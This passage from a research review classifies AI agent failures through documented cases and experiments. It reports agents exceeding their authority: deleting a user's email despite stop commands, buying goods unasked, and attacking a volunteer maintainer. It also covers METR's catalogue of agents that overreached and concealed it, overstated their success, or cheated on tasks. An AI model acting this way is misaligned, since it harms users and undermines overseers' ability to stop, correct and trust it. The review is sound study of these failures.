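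Wang and colleagues' two coders independently labelled 139 incidents, a fifth of the corpus. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the twelve modes and 0.95 for the two autonomy bands. It was lowest for accumulated behavioural drift (0.74) and also relatively low for "failure goes undetected" (0.80). These two modes are probably the closest to silent degradation, so silent degradation may be harder to label consistently than an obvious overstep.

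The coders had spent more than sixteen rounds working out the definitions together, so two people new to the codebook might agree less than these figures suggest. Some modes are also so rare that a couple of disagreements would noticeably change the result. "No effective repair" applies to 42 of the 695 incidents, so a typical sample of 139 would contain about eight. Both coders also relied on the same public reports, so they could agree on a label that would turn out to be wrong when checked against the agent's logs.

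Kumar and colleagues report no kappa for the registry, and they were right to leave out an agreement figure. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This is a good way to catch slips and omissions, but it can't show which labels the second person would have chosen independently, because it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to come up with the same one.

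They do show how much judgements about causal role could affect the results. They flagged 113 records in which that role was debatable, for instance because it was unclear whether the agent or a person had taken the decisive step. Among the records they coded as "agent acted", 33% involved realized harm. Depending on how the contested records were reassigned, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

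### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Wang and colleagues' coders gave each incident every mode that its sources supported. The twelve counts therefore add up to 1,142 labels for 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each, and the percentages of incidents add up to 164%. Boundary violations occurred in 38% of incidents and make up 23% of labels. Many of those incidents also appear under other modes, so the percentages for the other modes add up to more than the remaining 62%.

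Some researchers and journalists prefer one label per case, because the shares then add up to 100%. Those shares depend on how they choose between labels that fit equally well. In a hypothetical set of ten incidents, all involve an unauthorised action. In six, the agent also lacks information it needs. Four go unnoticed for days, including three of those six.

| Rule | Rogue action | Context blindness | Silent degradation | Total |
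|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label that fits | 100% | 60% | 40% | 200% |
| Behaviour takes priority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cause takes priority, then behaviour | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Discovery takes priority, then cause, then behaviour | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Each of the four rules gives a different breakdown of the same ten incidents. A reader who sees only the final percentages cannot tell that a different category could have ranked first under another rule.

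The registry's OWASP tags carry this risk too. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 tags to the 451 records that the OWASP list covers, and 350 of these records have more than one. They store one tag per record as primary, so counting only primary tags would discard 513 of the 964, more than half. The choice of primary tag also partly reflects how the team built the dataset, because tags that the curator had already entered by hand generally stayed ahead of those the team's rules added later.

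Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative. A single list that mixes causes, behaviours and ways of noticing probably cannot. Separate fields would avoid much of the difficulty, as the registry's class and autonomy fields already do. With separate fields for the cause, the behaviour and how people found out, a coder could record all three for the Replit deletion instead of choosing one.

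## Context blindness: acting without information the task required

An agent might book a dentist's appointment for a Tuesday because its context doesn't include the fact that the practice is closed that day. A much more capable model with the same context would probably book the same slot. There are five main ways an agent can end up acting without a fact it needs.

| What happened to the information | Example | What the trace would contain | What would prevent it |
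|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody supplied it | The user never mentioned being away next Tuesday | No sign of the fact and no attempt to find it | Fuller instructions, or an agent that asks before booking |
| It was out of date | The harness loaded the calendar this morning, and a meeting has since filled the slot | The old version, ideally with the time of loading | Reading the calendar again just before changing it |
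| The agent couldn't reach it | The email service refused a request | An error or empty result, after which the agent carried on | A harness that stops the job when an essential lookup fails |
| The harness dropped it while shortening the context | The user's first message said not to confirm anything yet, and a summary replaced that message | The fact in the early steps but not in the later ones | Storing instructions separately and adding them back after each summary |
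| The model gave it no weight | The practice's email gives its closing days, and the agent books one of them anyway | The fact in the same input that led to the mistake | A better model, or a check outside the model that blocks the booking |

A failed lookup is the easiest of these to find, because it leaves an error in the trace. The Replit agent's false statement about rollbacks belongs here, if the company's explanation was right. Stale data looks like fresh data, so an investigator has to compare it with the calendar's history. When nobody supplied a fact, the trace has no sign of the omission, and only someone who already knows what the job required will notice it.

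Much of the recent experimental work is about information that disappears when the harness shortens the context.

### How a harness shortens a long context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that reads several hundred emails may well fill it. The harness then asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far, and replaces most or all of the earlier history with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever a compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

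*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models summarized histories of about 100,000 tokens in a few hundred tokens, a ratio of roughly 180 to 1.

An agent can often recover the facts of its task by looking again, since the emails are still in the inbox and the code is still on the disk. But a user's instruction about how to do the work may exist only in the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why standard tests of agents miss the loss of such instructions. An agent can lose an instruction and still score well, because the score mostly measures whether it finished the job.

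### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, set OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to work on her email. She ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. She had tried the same job for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this had made her overconfident.

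According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she added her real inbox. She asked it to check this one too and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces her post with this wording and includes a description of her screenshot of what happened next.

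The agent began running commands to clear out old mail. It labelled one of them a "nuclear option", which would trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there.

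Her messages may have failed because the harness didn't recognise them as commands. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. Before that, the software probably treated both as ordinary conversation. The notes don't mention Yue, but the choice of phrases is hard to explain unless her case prompted it. Even the new version requires the phrase to stand alone, so "Stop don't do anything" might still not have worked.

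Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She could have observed the compaction directly, since OpenClaw's documentation describes a status command that counts compactions. But unless she also read the summary that compaction produced, she was inferring that the instruction was lost, and the screenshots she shared were of the chat.

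The inference is a good one because it explains why the small inbox had caused no trouble for weeks, but there are other possible explanations. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she said afterwards that she might have missed one and that she hadn't figured this part out. The archiving job is another possible cause. If the agent had permission to archive mail in the other accounts, a summary could have merged the two jobs and extended that permission to the new inbox.

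The agent's later account doesn't help much to establish whether it had Yue's instruction in its context during the deletions. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces an exchange in which Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This appears to contradict her explanation, but her question restated the instruction, so the model had it in context when it answered. The agent's apology also contains the claim that it trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails, which may be where the press got the number.

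### Repeating the inbox experiment 100 times

Wang, Zhang and colleagues set up a similar situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, mostly from the public Enron archive. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens.

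The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each one five times, using a different neutral message each time, such as "Keep going." None of the messages gave permission to delete anything.

The agent deleted no emails in any run before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted one or more emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary omitted the rule (37%).

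In a second set of 100 continuations from the same summaries, the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one case it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another it called the deletion tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore show that Yue's explanation is possible, but they don't confirm it. They tested one model, and the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Repeating the rule didn't bring deletions back to zero, perhaps because some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

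### Removing a rule and putting it back

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the same mechanism on seven models. Each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that required breaking the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it 59% of the time, and GLM-5.1 never did.

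Chen then edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary without the rule, and never when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. Because only the rule changed, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between lost rules and bad behaviour.

Another test swapped the models that wrote the summaries. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. An incident report that names only the model running the agent could therefore attribute the failure to the wrong model.

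The effect of compaction also depended on where the rules were stored. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the user had given the rules as standing instructions, but had no effect when the same rules were in the system prompt, which the harness kept intact. Moving important rules into the system prompt therefore seems an easy precaution.

The 30% figure depends on how tight the harness's word limit is. Chen deliberately used a tight limit, and in a separate test, cutting it from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

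### How often real instructions disappear

Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent and found that 81% of 269 instructions survived the next summary.

The higher figure is probably closer to everyday use of a good coding agent. Most of the histories behind the 17% were separate conversations joined together, with one unrelated rule added, and most of the models writing the summaries were fairly small. However, all 44 real sessions came from one product, Claude Code, and a long session can involve many compactions.

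The losses accumulate over those compactions. Salle and colleagues also gave three newer models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The number of omissions varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

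In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait for approval is among the types lost most often.

A fairly simple remedy is to keep the user's lasting instructions in a separate list. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any such instructions into the list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured over 90% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

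### Missing information or a model error?

If a required fact was in the context and the model didn't use it, the failure looks more like a model error than a case of missing information. Supplying more information, the usual remedy for context blindness, wouldn't have prevented it. A researcher who wants to know what to fix should probably count such cases separately, even though common definitions of context blindness include them.

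Chen's edit suggests a way to tell whether a bad action was due to a missing fact or to the model. An engineer can take the exact input that led to the action, add the missing fact, and run the model again several times. If the bad action stops, the missing fact was the problem, but if the original input already contained the fact, the model was at fault.

The answer will often be a matter of degree. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule cut deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains only part of the problem. The harness can also contribute to the failure when the fact was present. Models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long context, as Salle and colleagues note, so a harness that loads hundreds of full emails can make an instruction less effective even though it is still in the context.

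Even when a trace shows that an agent lost a rule and later broke it, the loss may not have caused the violation. In the programming tasks, agents started cheating before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in view, so losing the rules can't explain why the cheating began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary.

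A press report seldom contains enough information to make any of these distinctions. It typically covers what the user asked for and what the agent did, which look the same whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it. The public records of Yue's case differ on this point. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that "ignored her commands". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which rests on a single Business Insider article, reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. A researcher would classify the event differently depending on which record they read.

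This case is unusually well documented, with an expert witness, the exact instruction and a screenshot showing times. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that the reports behind their 695 incidents rarely gave even basic details, such as whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background, consistently enough to classify the incidents by them.

OpenClaw saves each summary in the session's history file, so a file on Yue's Mac mini would probably show whether the summary kept her instruction. Any figure for failures caused by lost context, such as the claim that 65% of enterprise agent failures come from context drift, needs this kind of evidence for each failure counted.

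## Rogue actions: doing what the user had not authorised

Summer Yue's agent took a rogue action when it deleted her email, whether it had lost her instruction or ignored it. The label is fairly easy to apply because it doesn't depend on why the agent acted, but it covers at least four kinds of conduct, which need different evidence.

| Conduct | Example | Evidence needed | Can an outsider judge it without the trace? |
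|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the scope of a request | Asked to clear Tuesday afternoon, the agent also cancels lunch | The exact request, what the agent did, and what the user meant | Usually, though people may disagree about what the words covered |
| Treating a request for information as permission to act | Asked when the dentist is free, the agent books a slot | The exact request, any earlier permission, and proof of the action | Yes |
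| Knowingly crossing a stated limit | Told not to contact the practice, the agent emails it | Proof that the limit was in the context, and signs that the model recognised it | No, only that the agent crossed the limit |
| Concealing the breach | The agent emails the practice and tells the user that it contacted nobody | A false or incomplete report, and proof that the agent had the correct information | No, only that the report was false |

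"Knowingly" means that the limit was in the context and that the agent's reasoning or actions show the model treating it as a limit, for example by restating the ban just before breaking it. The word doesn't imply anything about what a model experiences.

### A request for information that became a purchase

In 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He described the test in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

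Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to the delivery service Instacart, where he had a saved credit card. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the bill to $31.43.

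The request and the card charge are enough to show that this was unauthorised, so no trace is needed. Wang and colleagues code it as a boundary violation, in which an agent turned a request for information into an action with consequences. OpenAI said that Operator should ask for confirmation before any purchase and had fallen short of its safeguards. The company was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's egg purchase wasn't the only case.

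It is harder to say whether Operator crossed a limit it had been given. Fowler never told it not to buy anything. OpenAI's confirmation rule may have been in the system prompt, in which case the model had the rule and broke it. But if separate software was supposed to catch purchases, the model may not have had the rule in its context. The model may also have taken Fowler's remark about adding eggs to the basket as permission to buy them.

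Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, nearly $12 too low. Fowler's explanation is that Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. Operator had also misread a price in another of his tests, when it missed a minus sign and reported a $13 saving on his internet bill as a $13 plan. Misreading seems much more likely than concealment for the eggs too, though only the trace could show which figures the model had.

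### An attack that nobody admits ordering

In February 2026 an AI agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because an AI had generated it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice". The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that Yue had used.

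Wang and colleagues also count this as a boundary violation. The agent's task was to contribute code, but it attacked a named volunteer's reputation. Whether the attack was unauthorised, however, depends on what the agent's owner had asked for, and for some time nobody knew who the owner was.

The owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The owner had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, told it to blog frequently, and usually answered its messages about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. A key sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

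The agent's personality file contained instructions to push back and not to stand down, but it also contained "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule." The post arguably followed the first two instructions and broke the third. The agent could edit this file, and the owner didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. If the agent added it, it is hard to say what the owner authorised, because the owner had authorised an agent that could rewrite its own instructions.

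In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reconstructed what the agent was doing from the account's public activity. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who wanted the attack, since the owner could have sent the agent a message at any point.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the owner ordered it, someone used an agent to harass a volunteer, and the agent did what it was told. By the victim's own estimate, then, there is a one in four chance that the case doesn't belong among rogue actions. The agent's full logs might settle the question, but Shambaugh had only its activity on GitHub. The owner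 had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

### Crossing a known limit and hiding it

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to collect cases of the two kinds of conduct that are hardest to judge from outside. The June 2026 version of its catalogue lists 44 incidents in which, according to METR, agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported the same total. It was published after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked another AI company during a test.

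The incidents came from three sources:

- METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it supplied 18. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are the reports a developer publishes about a model's testing and behaviour, and three came from an OpenAI blog post.
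- Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment supplied two anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) rates every incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then placed each incident within its tier. It scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to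 detect reliably.

Seven of the 44 incidents involve Opus 4.7, so in those cases the model graded its own conduct. METR has published the prompts and scores, so someone could fairly easily repeat the grading with another company's model.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that had successfully erased its logs would be unlikely to appear in it. METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

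The 25 also don't show that deception accompanies 57% of overreach in general, because METR chose its most interesting cases and companies chose which of theirs to publish. METR had transcripts of its own 18 test runs, but many of the public descriptions are very short, which makes it hard to judge what an agent did "knowingly".

Almost half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards. None of the 24 public incidents comes from Google or Meta, although METR studied models from both for the same assessment. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more, because a developer that describes its agents' misconduct in detail raises its own count, while one that publishes nothing is counted only for what METR or somebody else finds. Among Anthropic's own models, the catalogue has 13 public incidents for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6, which could reflect the models' behaviour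 or just how much Anthropic wrote about each.

With a full set of transcripts, researchers can count misconduct without relying on what companies choose to publish. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "overselling", which would include claiming more success than the agent had achieved, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from one collection of coding transcripts and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from another. These rates differ too much for either to represent coding agents in general.

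### Damage without an attacker

Companies that suffer damage may care more about the damage than about what the agent knew. Cyera, a data-security company, collected cases by the damage done. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, AI-safety research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system directly caused harm in a company's live systems and no attacker was involved.

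The largest group is 65 cases in which agents deleted data or destroyed code. Most involved coding agents that could run destructive commands without anyone confirming them. Other cases look more like misread requests. One user reported asking Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency trade. The agent moved nearly all of the available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency worth roughly a dollar a unit), into the user's futures trading account.

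The report's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, 30 more than the 188. Some incidents may fall into two categories, but the report doesn't mention any overlap. Its chart also shows 69 deletions where the text gives 65, and 10 cases of financial harm where the text gives 19.

A longer version of Halamish and Tokarev's report mentions "three separate incidents" in which agents stuck in loops ran up bills of $47,000 each. These could be three incidents with identical bills, or one story retold three times with slightly different details.

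Some of the examples are also doubtful cases of an agent causing damage. One is a leak of customer records from the Sears chatbot, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to a publicly accessible database or interface. Those records could have leaked without the chatbot doing anything.

They explain the damage by saying that an agent pursues its goal "past a line the agent was never told about". This fits the cryptocurrency transfer, but not their account of the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent overrode explicit safety instructions, or another case in which Claude Code revealed secret keys despite explicit prohibitions. The 188 therefore include breaches of both stated and unstated limits, and the report doesn't give the number of each.

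Cyera has a commercial interest in this subject. Two months later it launched Agent Guardian, a product meant to solve the problem that Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) and the rest of its series discuss. Halamish and Tokarev do admit that their collection is skewed towards dramatic, public incidents. Their main recommendation, to require approval before an agent does anything irreversible, seems sensible regardless of Cyera's commercial interest.

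### Overstepping a limit that nobody stated

Experiments avoid the problem of missing traces. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. METR also had 44 cases, but the two collections were made separately. The team turned each case into a test, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, such as a vague request, a tempting shortcut or a malicious instruction in a file.

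Each of the 286 tasks came with an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and a list of specific actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, but didn't authorise it to post from the user's account. During one run, the agent posted a reply there that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

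The agent could take the unauthorised action in the test environment, but it could always finish the task without doing so. A simulated user answered questions and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, but never mentioned the limits unprompted. The team ran each task once for every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A model checked each run for the listed actions, and a person who independently labelled 100 of the runs agreed with it on 97.

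Agents took an unauthorised action in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%.

| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Best and worst of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions and ordinary pressures, in matched tasks | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Action with and without direct harm, in matched tasks | 17.9% and 20.8% |
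| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. But 481 of the 1,315 violations happened in tasks where the action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. Most incident databases would leave out cases like these, because they record cases of harm.

Consulting the user may help, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. In 313 runs, the agent both contacted the user and exceeded its authority, and in 214 of these, the agent first contacted the user only after taking an unauthorised action.

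Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and 118 of the 286 included a malicious instruction, so the rate for ordinary errands is probably lower. But the judge looked only for the listed actions, so it may have missed other ways in which the agents overstepped. The runs were also limited to five minutes or 35 steps, and more could go wrong in a job that takes days.

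The 19.2% mostly concerns misread requests and unrequested actions. The researchers deliberately kept the agents from seeing any text that revealed the specific limit, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents knowingly break rules. In Chen's compaction experiments, by comparison, no model broke a rule that was still in context. Stating a limit outright seems likely to help a good deal, although the models and tasks were different and METR's catalogue suggests that it doesn't always help.

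Some cases remain disputed even with a complete trace and a written contract. In one run the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers, along with a short memo. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, while the model acting as judge treated the extra details as context. There was no dispute over what the AI agent had sent, only over how much the request for "dates" covered.

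### The argument over the word "rogue"

Fowler wrote that Operator "went rogue" when it spent his money without approval and despite a safeguard. There is a reasonable case for the word because buying something against a rule, unlike getting a price wrong, is a breach of trust as well as a mistake, and "error" doesn't convey this. METR also uses the word, defining a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This definition depends on what people knew and allowed, not on what the agents were trying to do.

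The objection is that "rogue" suggests rebellion, for which there is usually no evidence. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses the word in its headline but explains that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". The AI Incident Database marks the intent behind the egg purchase as "Unintentional". METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived in order to finish, or to seem to have finished, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

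Cyera prefers to call these agents "helpful", and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* criticises existing frameworks for treating failures without an attacker as edge cases. But "helpful" also implies a motive, and a user's bug report can't establish that an agent meant to help any more than it can establish that the agent rebelled. Halamish and Tokarev themselves struggle to avoid attributing motives. They write that "there is no intent" in any of their cases, but later that nothing stood between an agent's "intent and the execution".

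Calling an action "rogue" seems fair when a trace shows that the agent had a limit in its context, recognised it and crossed it anyway. Some of METR's transcripts may show this. The public evidence on Fowler's eggs supports "unauthorised" but not "rogue". For the attack on Shambaugh, even "unauthorised" depends largely on the account of an anonymous owner who had good reason to deny ordering it.

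## Silent degradation: failures that raise no alarm

Geoffrey Fowler learned that Operator had bought eggs because his phone alerted him to the purchase. If Operator had only searched the wrong shops and reported a price that wasn't the lowest, he might never have known. That would have been silent degradation, which can happen in three ways.

| Mechanism | Example | What ordinary monitoring would show |
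|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a failure as a success | It moves the wrong appointment and tells the user that the job is done | A successful change to the calendar |
| The agent carries a small error into later steps | It misreads the date of the appointment, then cancels a meeting and books a taxi for the wrong day | A series of successful tool calls |
| Quality falls after a change to the model, data, tools or servers | After an update, it books the wrong slot in 8 jobs out of 100 instead of 5 | The same speed and number of errors as before |

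Companies usually monitor software by checking whether it responds, how long it takes and how many requests end in a crash or an error code. These checks would miss all three failures, because every program did what the agent asked. The calendar received a valid request to move an appointment, and nothing in the request showed that the user meant a different one. A failure can enter a database only after somebody notices it, so silent failures are probably underrepresented.

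### Failures that look like successes

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested customer-service agents at a simulated airline. Each agent had a written policy to follow, but the airline's tools would carry out any correctly formatted request, including one the policy forbade. If an agent cancelled a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation, the tool reported success.

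An agent running gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, attempted 50 tasks five times each and succeeded in 29.6% of the attempts. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. This figure seems to include runs in which the agent did not make a required change, so the agent may not have broken a rule in some of them.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar test on the same airline benchmark with a different model, Qwen3-235B. In 54 of 100 runs, the agent made at least one change that wasn't in the reference solution. It made unnecessary changes in 35 of these runs, got the details of a change wrong in 9, and did both in 10.

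The simulated airline makes silent failures unusually likely. In the same benchmark's retail setting, the tools check many of the rules themselves, so attempting a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. The 78% therefore partly reflects how the airline's tools work.

### Errors that later steps build on

An agent can also make one small mistake early and do everything else correctly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that failures can compound when agents take many steps on their own. As a rough illustration, if each step had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, about 40% of 50-step jobs would contain at least one.

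Wang and colleagues give an example from Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In their account, Lovable's agent wrote an access check that let strangers in and kept legitimate users out, and more than 170 apps shipped with this flaw. But Wang and colleagues appear to have merged two separate findings.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the March 2025 scan that identified the 170 apps. Matt Palmer and a colleague examined 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. Many of these apps keep their data in an outside database, which needs rules about which records each visitor may read. The researchers' script opened each homepage, found its requests for data, and changed them to retrieve everything in the table. In 170 apps (10.3%), the rules were missing or inadequate. The exposed information included names, phone numbers and payment details.

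The inverted access check was in a single app. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found this flaw and 15 other vulnerabilities in February 2026. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* lists that app separately from the 170. Anyone relying on the merged version would count one event instead of two and wrongly conclude that 170 apps had the same faulty code.

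The missing rules are a better example of a silent failure than the inverted check, which should be easier to notice because it also locks out legitimate users. An app without the rules works normally for its intended users, so its builder can add features, test them and publish the app without seeing a problem.

Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule worked. In May he returned to the app where he had first found the problem and created a record marked "paid" without paying.

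Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same vulnerability. Palmer scanned only the homepages of showcase projects, so his 10.3% isn't an estimate for all Lovable apps. Lovable disputes the official vulnerability record, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

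### Declines after a change

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed postmortems, or explanations of what went wrong in a technical failure. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's models in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to Anthropic's coding agent and two related products in March and April 2026.

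| What changed | Effect | Dates | Reported share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not given |
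| New code for choosing each token exposed a hidden compiler bug | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Not given |
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not given |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not given |
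| A new line in the system prompt limited how much the agent wrote | Worse code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not given |

The end dates are when Anthropic deployed its last fix or reversal on its own service. The routing fix took longer to reach some cloud platforms.

The routing fault peaked at 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

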